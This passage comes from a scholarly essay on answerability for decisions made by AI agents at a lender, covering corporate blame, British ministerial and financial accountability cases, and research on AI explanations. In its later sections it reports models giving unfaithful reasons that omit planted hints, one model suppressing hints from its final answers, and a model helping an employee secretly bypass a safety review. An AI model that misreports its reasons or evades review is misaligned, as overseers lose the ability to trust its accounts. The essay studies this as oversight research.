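List also suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence, one that runs on people instead of electronics. He recognizes that humans are more closely connected to a group than to a machine, because they make up the group but usually only design and operate the machine. He also considers whether a company is conversable only because its members are, in which case an AI system, which has no human members, might have nothing to make it conversable. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to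 reasons, and that different mechanisms could produce that responsiveness.

List draws on the comparison between AI systems and companies in proposing that high-stakes AI be allowed only where the AI or a legal representative can bear responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous. It adds that assigning liability to a representative can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only by applying principles of group responsibility that need their own justification. If so, defending List's proposal requires answering whether a company can itself be responsible.

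### Guilt without a person to feel it

According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, Sepinwall argues that a company can't be blameworthy, because it makes sense to blame only those who can feel guilt, and companies have no feelings. She doesn't mean this as an excuse for corporate wrongdoing. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, sees a paradox, since companies can do blameworthy things but lack the capacities that would make them suitable targets of angry blame. He thinks the paradox disappears if we accept more than one kind of responsibility.

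Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, argue that a company can have an equivalent of guilt. They imagine Acme, a manufacturer of industrial chemicals that aims to be both profitable and environmentally responsible. Acme's board decides by reasoning from the company's commitments, which may differ from the board members' own, and employees carry out the plan whether or not they agree with it. Björnsson and Hess argue that these commitments have the same role in Acme's decisions as beliefs, desires and intentions have in a person's rational decisions. If that is enough to make Acme an agent, then a structure that does for Acme what guilt does for a moral agent should be enough to give it an equivalent of guilt.

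Such a structure might lead the lender to look for wrongful refusals, treat them as wrongs rather than mere costs, and apologize and make amends without pressure from a court. One way to tell this from feigned remorse would be to check whether the lender also apologized to people who were never going to sue.

Björnsson and Hess conclude that if this style of argument shows that companies can believe and want things, it also shows that companies can have something close enough to guilt for moral agency. They accept that some readers will find this conclusion absurd and reject the whole approach.

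In *I, Volkswagen*, Collins (2022) objects that philosophers who defend corporate blameworthiness often treat companies as complicated robots, yet we don't blame robots. Collins thinks this is because robots lack moral self-awareness, which blameworthiness requires. Companies would seem to lack it too, but unlike robots, they are partly made of people. Collins argues that under certain conditions a company's moral self-awareness can be located in an individual member, so that the company realizes it has done wrong when that member does.

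Philosophers commonly hold that groups can be blameworthy but, because they are not sentient, have no moral rights. Collins argues in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights* that the best case for group blameworthiness also casts doubt on the claim that groups lack rights.

The two accounts may lead to similar conclusions about an ordinary company, but they lead to different ones when AI systems replace its members. Suppose the lender has 40 employees and replaces them one at a time with AI systems that do the same work equally well. On Björnsson and Hess's argument, moral agency depends on how the company's parts work together, and employees already carry out its plans for their own reasons or for none. The argument therefore gives no obvious reason to think that the company's moral agency would change at any point. On Collins's account, the company would lose its moral self-awareness when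 the last person who could supply it left, unless the AI systems had moral self-awareness of their own.

Both results are a little strange. The first allows a company made entirely of software to have the equivalent of a guilty conscience. The second lets a large company stop being blameworthy because one person resigned. Collins's result seems easier to accept if the other 39 members are systems that can't understand that they have wronged anyone. But it gives the lender a perverse incentive to remove its last human so that it can escape blame. A defender of Collins could reply that the people who removed that human would be to blame for doing so.

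Collins's account also shows why a human on the organization chart may not be enough. If the agents handle every complaint and the director never hears of the baker, it is hard to see how the lender could be aware, through the director, of having wronged the baker.

This dispute is mainly about blame, and a duty to give reasons plausibly requires less than blame does. Like the committee of three, the lender can have reasons of its own, and it can change its policy when someone shows those reasons are bad. That seems enough for it to owe the baker an answer, even if Sepinwall is right that it can't feel guilty. But if Sparrow and Flenady are right that a person must stand behind the answer, an AI-run company could owe answers that nobody in it was able to give.

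### Three replies to the baker

The agents could reply to the baker within seconds: "Your repayments would be 900 dollars a month, which is 120 percent of your monthly income of 750." The baker, who earns 3,000 a month, would spot the mistake at once. This might be the most useful of the three replies for getting the loan, and if the lender had authorized the agents to correct their own errors, the baker could have the money the same day.

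But the agents could only repeat what someone had told them about why the lender had trusted them with the decision. They also wouldn't owe the baker anything if they got the reply wrong. The law could change part of this. List mentions a 2017 European Parliament report that recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, making them responsible for making good any damage they cause. An AI system with that status and some money could compensate the baker, but being liable in this way wouldn't make it answerable.

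The company's reply would carry more weight, because the lender can reverse the refusal, pay compensation and promise to put the box back on the form, and its promises will still bind it after the present staff have left. However, the agents could write the company's letter as easily as their own. No one at the lender would then have thought, read or meant the words "We are sorry, and we take full responsibility". The lender might have to keep the promises in the letter, but on Sparrow and Flenady's view nobody would have vouched for the reasons in it.

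The director could write: "The system treated your quarterly income as annual. I approved it after tests that didn't include anyone paid quarterly. I have reversed the decision, and we are checking other refusals for the same mistake." The baker can question each part of this and, if any of it is false, knows who got it wrong. The director may also find the letter unpleasant to write, which Vallor and Vierkant consider part of its value. But the director can make these promises only because the lender has given them the authority.

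The director can't write 1,000 such letters a month with much care. Suppose the agents draft all of them and the director spends the month checking 100 chosen at random. If 20 of the 1,000 drafts give a false reason, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 88 percent. That might be enough for the director to vouch for the agents' general reliability, or to discover that they are unreliable. But on average the sample would include only two of the 20, leaving 18 people with a false reason that no human had checked. They would be in the same position as the patient whose diagnosis came from a system when a professional had checked only a sample of its output.

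A better arrangement would have the agents reply first and the director take over whenever an applicant disputes the reply. If 100 of the 1,000 disputed it, the director would have 1.6 hours for each. The company would owe the answer throughout, so it would have to find someone else with the authority to reopen the file if the director resigned halfway through the baker's case.

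## Offices whose holders answer for decisions they did not make

If the credit director resigns, the next director has to answer the baker's letter. Governments and companies have long relied on offices like this, whose holders answer for the work of many other people and sometimes for decisions made before they arrived. These offices show how far people can answer for what they do not control, and what happens when someone holds the position in name only.

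### The minister who never saw the file

During the Second World War, the British government requisitioned a factory owned by a company called Carltona. The law gave this power to a minister, but a civil servant had made the decision, so the company argued that the order was invalid. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person. The official's decision therefore counted as the minister's, and the minister had to answer to Parliament for it. A minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior to handle it would have to answer for that choice too.

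A minister may have to answer for a decision without knowing that anyone was making it. But the minister chooses who decides, sets their instructions, and can dismiss officials who decide badly. The minister owes the answer to Parliament rather than to the company. Carltona's owners could ask a member of Parliament to raise the matter, but the ruling gave them no right to hear the minister's reasons.

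Some powers are too serious to delegate in this way. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the detention order and the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally. By contrast, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions on the Secretary of State's behalf as long as an officer is responsible for the computer's operation, though that officer need not look at any individual claim.

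### Crichel Down

The Crichel Down scandal of 1954 forced ministers to say what they owed Parliament when officials behaved badly. The Air Ministry had bought Crichel Down, 725 acres of farmland, as a bombing range before the war, and the land later passed to the Ministry of Agriculture. In 1952 Commander Marten asked to buy back the part that had belonged to his wife's family. The minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, refused and approved a sale to Crown Lands, which managed the Crown's estates and would run the land as one farm. Officials had promised earlier applicants that they would be considered, but the people arranging the sale didn't learn of this until Crown Lands already felt committed to its own tenant. A public inquiry found much bad conduct but no corruption.

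Dugdale gave two different kinds of answer in his speech to the House of Commons, recorded in Hansard (1954). He defended his own decision to keep the land as one farm on the grounds that food was short, his advisers thought a single farm would produce more, and he expected a return of about 5 percent. He had not made or broken the promises to the other applicants, but he offered no excuse for what had happened to them. He accepted full responsibility to Parliament for his officials' mistakes and announced his resignation.

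Even his defence of his own decision depended on what other people had told him. He had wrongly believed that the owners of most of the land had sold it voluntarily. The commission that advised him had sent its conclusions without the supporting evidence, and he regarded this as normal practice. A credit director who receives only the agents' recommendations is in much the same position.

The Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, closed the debate by setting out what a minister should do in four situations.

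| What the official did | What the minister should do |
|---|---|
| Carried out the minister's explicit order | Protect the official |
| Acted properly under the minister's policy | Protect and defend the official |
| Made a mistake or caused a delay that raised no important issue of policy and did not seriously involve anyone's rights | Admit the mistake, accept responsibility, promise to correct it and spare the official public criticism |
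| Did something reprehensible that the minister disapproved of and had not known about | Tell Parliament what happened, without having to defend it |

When an official has behaved reprehensibly, the minister is still responsible to Parliament "for the fact that something has gone wrong". This is a clear official statement that someone can owe an account of an act without having had any reasons for it. The minister doesn't have to invent reasons, whereas the man at the pump would have to if someone insisted that he justify poisoning the guests.

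However, the list does not cover an official's honest mistake that seriously affects someone's rights. Such a mistake is too serious for the third row of the table and not blameworthy enough for the fourth. The baker's refusal could easily be one. If the refusal was correct, it belongs in the second row, and the director should defend it.

Members of Parliament had also worried that government had grown too large for ministers to keep track of. Maxwell Fyfe replied that ministers could issue standing instructions and make rules about which important, difficult or politically dangerous matters officials must bring to them. Such instructions and rules are close to the normative agenda that Baum and colleagues recommend for AI agents.

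Dugdale's resignation is weaker evidence than his speech. The Spectator's *At Westminster* column reported that the inquiry had excused him from any responsibility for the "muddles and evasions". Herbert Morrison, speaking for the opposition, blamed the resignation on pressure from Dugdale's own backbenchers and asked why the junior ministers who had handled the matter day by day were staying. Ministers could accept all of Maxwell Fyfe's doctrine without ever resigning over an official's mistake, because the doctrine requires them to give an account of it.

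The case also helps explain why a new director must answer for agents that were already in use when they arrived. The commission had first recommended a single farm in 1950, under Dugdale's predecessor, but Dugdale still had to explain the history to Parliament in 1954. Kiener's causation clause would make it hard to say why a newcomer has this duty. It is easier to explain if the duty belongs to the office, because the newcomer then takes it on together with the power to put things right.

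### A named manager for each part of a bank

Ministers answer for whole departments, while British financial regulation divides a company into areas and makes a named person responsible for each. The UK introduced this system in 2016, after the financial crisis had damaged confidence in regulation, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Firms must get a regulator's approval before appointing someone to a senior management function, and a *statement of responsibilities* records what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can ask whether the manager took *reasonable steps* to prevent it.

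Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. His statement of responsibilities covered the bank's information technology, including its move from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, a supplier owned by TSB's new parent company, was to build and run the platform with the help of subcontractors. TSB switched over on a weekend in April 2018. The data moved successfully, but online, telephone and branch banking had serious failures, and some problems lasted for months.

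The immediate causes were faults in configuration, capacity and code. But the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, examined what Abarca had done to check that SABIS was ready. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), SABIS sent a letter about two weeks before the move, expressing confidence in the platform. Some tests were unfinished, and parts of the letter expressed hopes instead of reporting completed work. The letter also relied on assurances from subcontractors that contained caveats, and Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined those assurances critically. In a document recommending that the move go ahead, he wrote that he was satisfied with SABIS's letter, but the board's papers did not include the letter.

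The PRA also found that earlier problems with services already running on the new platform should have led TSB to formally reassess SABIS. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million, and it fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. The law firm Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* describes the case as the first of its kind under the conduct rules for senior managers.

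Abarca's office made him the person to ask about the outage, but the PRA punished him for failing to take reasonable steps. A manager who had investigated SABIS's claims thoroughly and still suffered an outage would have had a good answer. The arrangement therefore resembles strict moral answerability, with a penalty only for those whose answers reveal a fault. The case is good evidence that people can answer for events they did not direct. It is weak evidence that they can do so without any control, because Abarca could have taken every step the PRA found missing by dealing with the supplier before the weekend of the move.

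If the credit director worked for a British lender, the supplier's assurance that its agents read incomes correctly would be equivalent to SABIS's letter. Relying on that assurance would not be enough, especially if earlier refusals had looked odd. The director did test the agents on old applications, so the argument would be about whether those tests should have included people paid quarterly.

The regime does less for customers. Abarca answered to the regulator, the PRA, which published its notice in April 2023, five years after the outage. His statement of responsibilities did not entitle a customer who couldn't pay a bill that weekend to an explanation from him.

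### Managers who only observe

The UK is now loosening some of these rules. In April 2026, HM Treasury announced that it would repeal the detailed statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities and let regulators set their own, once Parliament passes the legislation. Many firms had complained about having to update the statements for every temporary change, while some respondents argued that statutory requirements stop responsibilities from becoming diluted. The regulators' new requirements will greatly affect how easily an outsider can find the right person to question.

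Firms would also be able to appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that this could let unsuitable people into these roles. The managers would still have the same duties.

Regulators have so far applied the existing regime to AI instead of writing a separate one. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to study the effects of AI on retail finance. The resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), forecasts that firms and consumers will delegate more decisions to AI. In *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), Slaughter and May quotes the review's finding that the framework "remains sound",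 then asks what happens when the human in the loop disappears.

According to Aveni's *Mills Review findings*, the senior managers regime works well when people operate AI systems, collaborate with them or act as consultants to them. It comes under strain when people only approve or observe what the systems do, because evidence of meaningful human control becomes hard to produce. Nearly all the people left in an AI-run organization are observers.

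Lawyers have focused on the words "reasonable steps". CMS's *The Mills Review* calls their application an open question, and Addleshaw Goddard doubts that a manager could escape responsibility for AI in their own area by pointing to the head of IT. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) reports that the FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. A parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. The lawyer David Rundle thought the examples did little to clarify what regulators expect, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

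The FCA added a page about AI agents in November. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they build a system or buy it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. This is a fairly demanding standard of knowledge, but a manager must still guess how many of 40,000 decisions to examine.

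The TSB case suggests how a manager who only observes could still take reasonable steps. Abarca failed at reassessment, evidence and follow-up, none of which required him to approve individual transactions. A credit director could likewise show that they tested the agents on unusual applications, investigated clusters of complaints and stopped the agents when something looked wrong. If those count as reasonable steps, the regime can work without a human in the loop, but only if the manager has the power to take them.

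### The president and the warehouse

An American court convicted a company officer, John Park, on even less. He was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and wrote to him. He consulted the company's legal department, which told him that a vice-president in Baltimore was dealing with the problem. When inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but rodents were still contaminating the food.

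Prosecutors charged Park personally as well as the company. He testified that he had delegated sanitation to dependable people and couldn't have done anything more constructive. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions 6–3.

The prosecution had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. It did not have to prove that he had taken part in the violation or intended it. The Court allowed a defence for an officer who was "powerless" to prevent or correct a violation. The dissenting justices objected that the trial judge's instructions let the jury convict Park without finding that he had even been negligent.

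Under *Park*, an officer can be guilty only if they could have done something about the violation, although the case is often taken to show that holding the office is enough. The Court did not require control over the particular warehouse on the particular day, but it allowed a defence of powerlessness. If Acme had given the title of president to someone who could neither spend money on cleaning nor dismiss the Baltimore manager, that person would have had this defence.

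The case concerns criminal liability, so it can't by itself settle who owes whom an explanation. But the court required the defendant to have some power before it would impose even a 250-dollar fine, so the case gives little support to the idea that a company can make someone answerable just by giving them a title.

### Directors who know nothing

Some people hold an office without doing its work. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the case of Lillian Pritchard, a director of a family firm that arranged insurance for insurance companies. Her sons took millions of dollars from the business, much of it clients' money, and recorded it as loans to shareholders. Pritchard had visited the office only once and had never read the firm's annual financial statements, which would have revealed what her sons were doing. The court held that she had been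 negligent, and her estate had to pay more than 10 million dollars.

A professional *nominee director* lends their name to a company for a fee while someone else makes the decisions. In the late 1990s, an English court disqualified Vass, a resident of the island of Sark who had held more than a thousand directorships. If he had worked on them for 160 hours a month, he could have given each company less than ten minutes a month. The credit director would have about the same time for each of 1,000 complaints, but Vass was supposed to help run the companies.

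In these rulings, the courts do not accept ignorance as an excuse from people who had a duty to find out. But liability is imposed after the event, and it can't give a nominee knowledge of why the company acted. Pritchard's estate could pay the firm's creditors, for example, but she could not have told them what her sons were thinking.

Laws that require human directors don't solve this problem. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, and Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. Since November 2025, the UK has also been phasing in identity verification for directors, which makes them easier to find. A lender could meet all these requirements with a verified human director who signs whatever the agents produce.

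### Companies with no members

Even that human may be unnecessary in an American limited liability company (LLC), which needs no board of directors. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that an LLC could end up with no human members. One person would form the company, sign an operating agreement that committed it to do whatever a piece of software decided, and then leave. The software wouldn't be a legal person, but the company would be, and it could own property and make contracts on the software's instructions.

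The obvious obstacle is that many states dissolve an LLC after a period without members, which a widely used model statute sets at 90 days. Bayern argued that the model statute's rule is only a default, which the operating agreement can override. As an alternative, he proposed two companies that own each other. Critics such as Matthew Scherer replied that this stretches the statutes beyond what courts would accept. It remains doubtful whether such a company would survive a serious challenge.

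If the company did survive, it could still be liable, and the baker might sue it and collect from its bank account. On some theories of group responsibility, it might even be an agent with reasons of its own. But nobody could withdraw the policy or vouch for an explanation of it, and the founder could truthfully claim to have no further say in the matter. In 2021, Wyoming created a kind of LLC that software could manage, but only if someone could update the underlying programs. This requirement means that someone can change the policy, but it doesn't guarantee that they will talk to the baker.

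A California law, AB 316, bars a related excuse. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. (A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument from Air Canada about its chatbot.) Defendants can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another party, so the law doesn't make them liable for everything their AI does. It also doesn't require either side to explain why the AI acted as it did.

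### What a real answerer needs

The examples suggest that, to answer for a decision in more than name, a person needs access to the record of what happened, authority to change the policy behind it, something to lose, and a duty to particular people.

| | Access to the record | Authority to change the policy | Something to lose | To whom they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dugdale | Limited in 1952, much better after the inquiry | Yes | His office | Parliament |
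| Abarca | Yes, though weaker for subcontractors | Yes, over how TSB used its supplier | Money and reputation | The regulator |
| Park | Yes, including the inspectors' letters | Yes | A small fine and a criminal record | A criminal court |
| Pritchard | Yes, but she never used it | Some, as a director | Her estate | A court, in a claim for the firm's creditors |
| Memberless company | Only through its software | No human has it | The company's assets | Possibly a court, with no member to speak for it |

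Authority to change the policy is a form of control, and it is the hardest condition to give up. The reasonable-steps test and the defence in *Park* both assume it, and Maxwell Fyfe relied on it when he said that ministers could manage a large department through standing instructions. A person without that authority can pass on an apology, like the airline desk agent Vallor and Vierkant describe, but can't tell the baker that the lender will do anything differently.

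Access to the record falls under the knowledge condition. The condition has to require access rather than actual knowledge, because otherwise Pritchard could have avoided answering by continuing not to read. But getting access can take power. TSB had no contracts with SABIS's subcontractors, which Linklaters suggests may have limited what it could see. A lender that buys agents from a supplier should therefore secure the right to inspect the agents' records before it needs them.

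Other people have some control over an officeholder who has something to lose. The duty to answer doesn't depend on that control, since a minister who is about to retire still owes Parliament the truth. But the risk of loss gives people a reason to prepare, and Abarca's fine presumably made other managers read their suppliers' letters more closely. Someone who expects an honest answer to end their career also has a motive to hide the record, and several firms told HM Treasury that individual accountability deters candidates from abroad. An AI-run company might respond by hiring someone with little to lose and paying them to take the blame.

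The condition these offices meet least well is a duty to particular people, which is not a form of control. Carltona's owners, TSB's customers and Acme's shoppers all had to rely on someone else to ask questions for them. American credit law comes closer to what the baker needs. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons from the lender, but the lender owes that statement as a company, and no named person has to defend it.

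The British regime makes a named manager responsible but doesn't entitle the applicant to an answer from that person. American law entitles the applicant to an answer, though no named person has to stand by it. A legislature could combine the two. A refused applicant could be entitled to reasons from the lender and, if those reasons seemed wrong, to a reply from the senior manager responsible for lending, who could reopen the file. A manager with 100 disputed cases a month would have time to do this.

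The manager would still depend on the record. After Crichel Down, the government could appoint a barrister to question the officials, compare their accounts with the letters they had written at the time, and work out who had misled whom. At an AI-run lender, the agents would have written most of the record, and the manager would need a way to check whether the reasons in it were the ones that produced the refusal.

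## Experiments on AI systems: stated reasons and named roles

A manager can't tell whether the agents' reasons are true just by reading them, because an invented reason can be as clear and sensible as a true one. An explanation is faithful when the reason it states matches what produced the decision. To test for faithfulness, researchers have to know what produced the decision, which is easiest when they introduce a cause themselves.

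### Planting a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they count the hint as an influence and check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

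If the hint changes 200 answers and the explanations mention it in 50 of those cases, 25 percent of the explanations are faithful on this measure. Unchanged answers don't count, because an explanation needn't mention a hint that made no difference. The measure is narrow, since an explanation can mention the hint and be wrong about everything else. Some of the 200 changes might also have happened without the hint, because models can give different answers to the same question on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this problem for faithfulness tests in general.

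The method goes back to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and co-authors. They gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always the first option, and the models began to favour that option, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Young reports that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, by planting six types of hint in academic test questions. Young reports that when a hint influenced the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought 25 percent of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a detailed explanation was no more likely to be faithful. When training rewards led models to rely more on hints, their chains of thought included this less than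 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment in 2026 on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for the least faithful model to 89.9 percent for the most faithful, and it also depended on the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
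|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without authorization | 79.4% |

Lenders whose files contain earlier decisions should be worried by the first row. If an applicant was wrongly refused and reapplies, the agents might follow the old decision and write a letter that cites income.

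DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's experiment, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the scoring was more generous. A different scoring method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. These figures are therefore more useful for comparing hints or models within one study than for predicting how often a lender's letters would be faithful.

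By a rougher, keyword-based count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 percent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93 percent of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, though the gap may be partly because final answers to multiple-choice questions are short. Either way, the lender should keep the chain of thought, because a director who can read it learns more than an applicant who receives only the final text.

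### Changing the application and asking again

Real loan applications contain no planted hints, but models also give unfaithful explanations without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found such explanations on ordinary test questions, with reasoning models more faithful but still not entirely so. Researchers can investigate a real decision by changing part of the input and seeing whether the output changes. For example, the credit director might resubmit an application with a higher income.

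Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI investigator to automate this. In one case, a model called Gemma said that a short piece of code picked a random number from 2 to 9, when the range was really 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although the first was not the maximum. When the investigator changed the names to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 attempts to 1. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review because its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold", and the person who wrote that line could answer for it.

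Each investigation took 5 to 15 experiments and cost one or two dollars. At that price, the director could investigate 100 disputed refusals for 100 to 200 dollars, although loan files may be longer and cost more. The investigators' written explanations could still be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues relied only on the measured effects of each change. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI predict which changes would matter.

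Explanations can be useful even when they are incomplete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. They had 18 models judge, for example, whether a particular employee was likely to leave a company, and explain why. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different employee, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

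(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If observers are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 85 percent with it, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so their explanations contained information about how they decided.

But some explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction, in about 15 percent of cases for the smallest models and 6 to 9 percent for leading ones. If a rate of 7 percent carried over to lending, about 70 of 1,000 letters would mislead applicants about how a similar application would fare. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contradicting a principle that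 someone who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt.

### Asking models about their internal states

If a model could observe its own internal activity, the lender might be able to ask the agents what had influenced them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this by inserting a concept into their internal activity. To represent text in capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activity while it read such text and subtracted its activity on ordinary text. He then added the difference to the model's activity during another conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time. They did so before writing anything from which they could have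 inferred it.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model consulted something like a record of its earlier state, and that someone could falsify the record.

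Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials that left the model's internal activity alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported injected thoughts in these trials. The models still couldn't tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the original test doesn't establish introspection, not that models lack it.

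Other results are mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own decisions were more informative than explanations by other models, including stronger ones, and attributed this partly to self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models have special access to how they will behave, but that success on one task doesn't reliably carry over to others. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour, but asking about the state produced almost no more reports than control conditions did.

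Even the favourable results would give the lender little to rely on, because detecting a planted concept one time in five falls far short of identifying which entry in a file led to a refusal.

### People who defend choices they never made

People are also unreliable when they explain their own judgments. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. The shoppers gave reasons other than position, and when asked directly, virtually all denied that position had mattered, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

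In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then handed over the chosen photograph so that the person could explain the choice. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that participants mentioned the switch at the time in only 13 percent of these trials, and that in most of the others they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that, on various linguistic measures, these reasons did not differ significantly from the ones people gave for their real choices.

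People may notice more than they say at the time. In a Singaporean replication, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 participants immediately reported 27 of 160 switches, or 16.9 percent. But by the end, 75 percent of the participants had reported at least one switch or mentioned a related problem. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, pupil size also suggested that people detected switches they didn't report.

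Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same trick on 50 people who were choosing the better of two AI-written replies. They did not notice 91 percent of the 200 switches. One participant chose a reply explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page instead showed the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

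Wu also told 15 AI models, falsely, that they had preferred the other reply. Nine accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time. But unlike the human participants, the models could reread their earlier choice and their reasons for it. When Wu removed the reasons and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, although six models still rejected nearly every false claim.

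Few people would be answerable if answerability required explaining oneself faithfully, and Vallor and Vierkant make a similar argument about knowledge and control. So an AI system's unfaithful explanations don't disqualify it from owing an answer, but they do give whoever answers for the system a reason to check those explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers could expose choice blindness only because they had recorded the original choice independently.

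The lender can record each decision, but a reason the agents give later may simply be made to fit the record. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes experiments in which models explained a "secret choice" from earlier in a game. Their explanations matched whichever choice the record showed. When the researchers had put both a choice and a reason in the record beforehand, the models gave that reason. The lender should therefore have the agents write down their reasons before they decide. This would prevent them from inventing a reason afterwards, though it wouldn't prove that the recorded reason produced the decision.

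### Why the lender refused and whether it should have

An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want to know what led to the refusal or whether good reasons support it. These questions can have different answers. Suppose the repayments would take 45 percent of an applicant's income, which is over the lender's limit, but the agents refused because an old note in the file recorded an earlier refusal. They would have refused at 20 percent too. Their letter says the repayments are too high.

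The letter gives a false account of why the lender refused, but it is still a perfectly good justification for refusing, and the applicant can check the arithmetic without knowing anything about AI. Unfaithfulness undermines only the claim about what led to the decision and doesn't show that the decision was wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent connection between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct.

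The actual reason still matters. That old note could lead the agents to refuse another applicant who can easily afford the repayments. And if they had been stricter with this applicant because of ethnicity, citing the 45 percent figure would not answer the complaint, since other applicants at 45 percent might have received loans. To find out, the director would have to compare similar applications or rerun this one with one detail changed.

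*Follow the Norm* defends a less demanding use of AI explanations. It argues that in an accountability relationship, a forum judges the account it receives rather than the hidden process behind the decision. An explanation that a model makes up after the decision can therefore still show which considerations the model treats as acceptable justifications.

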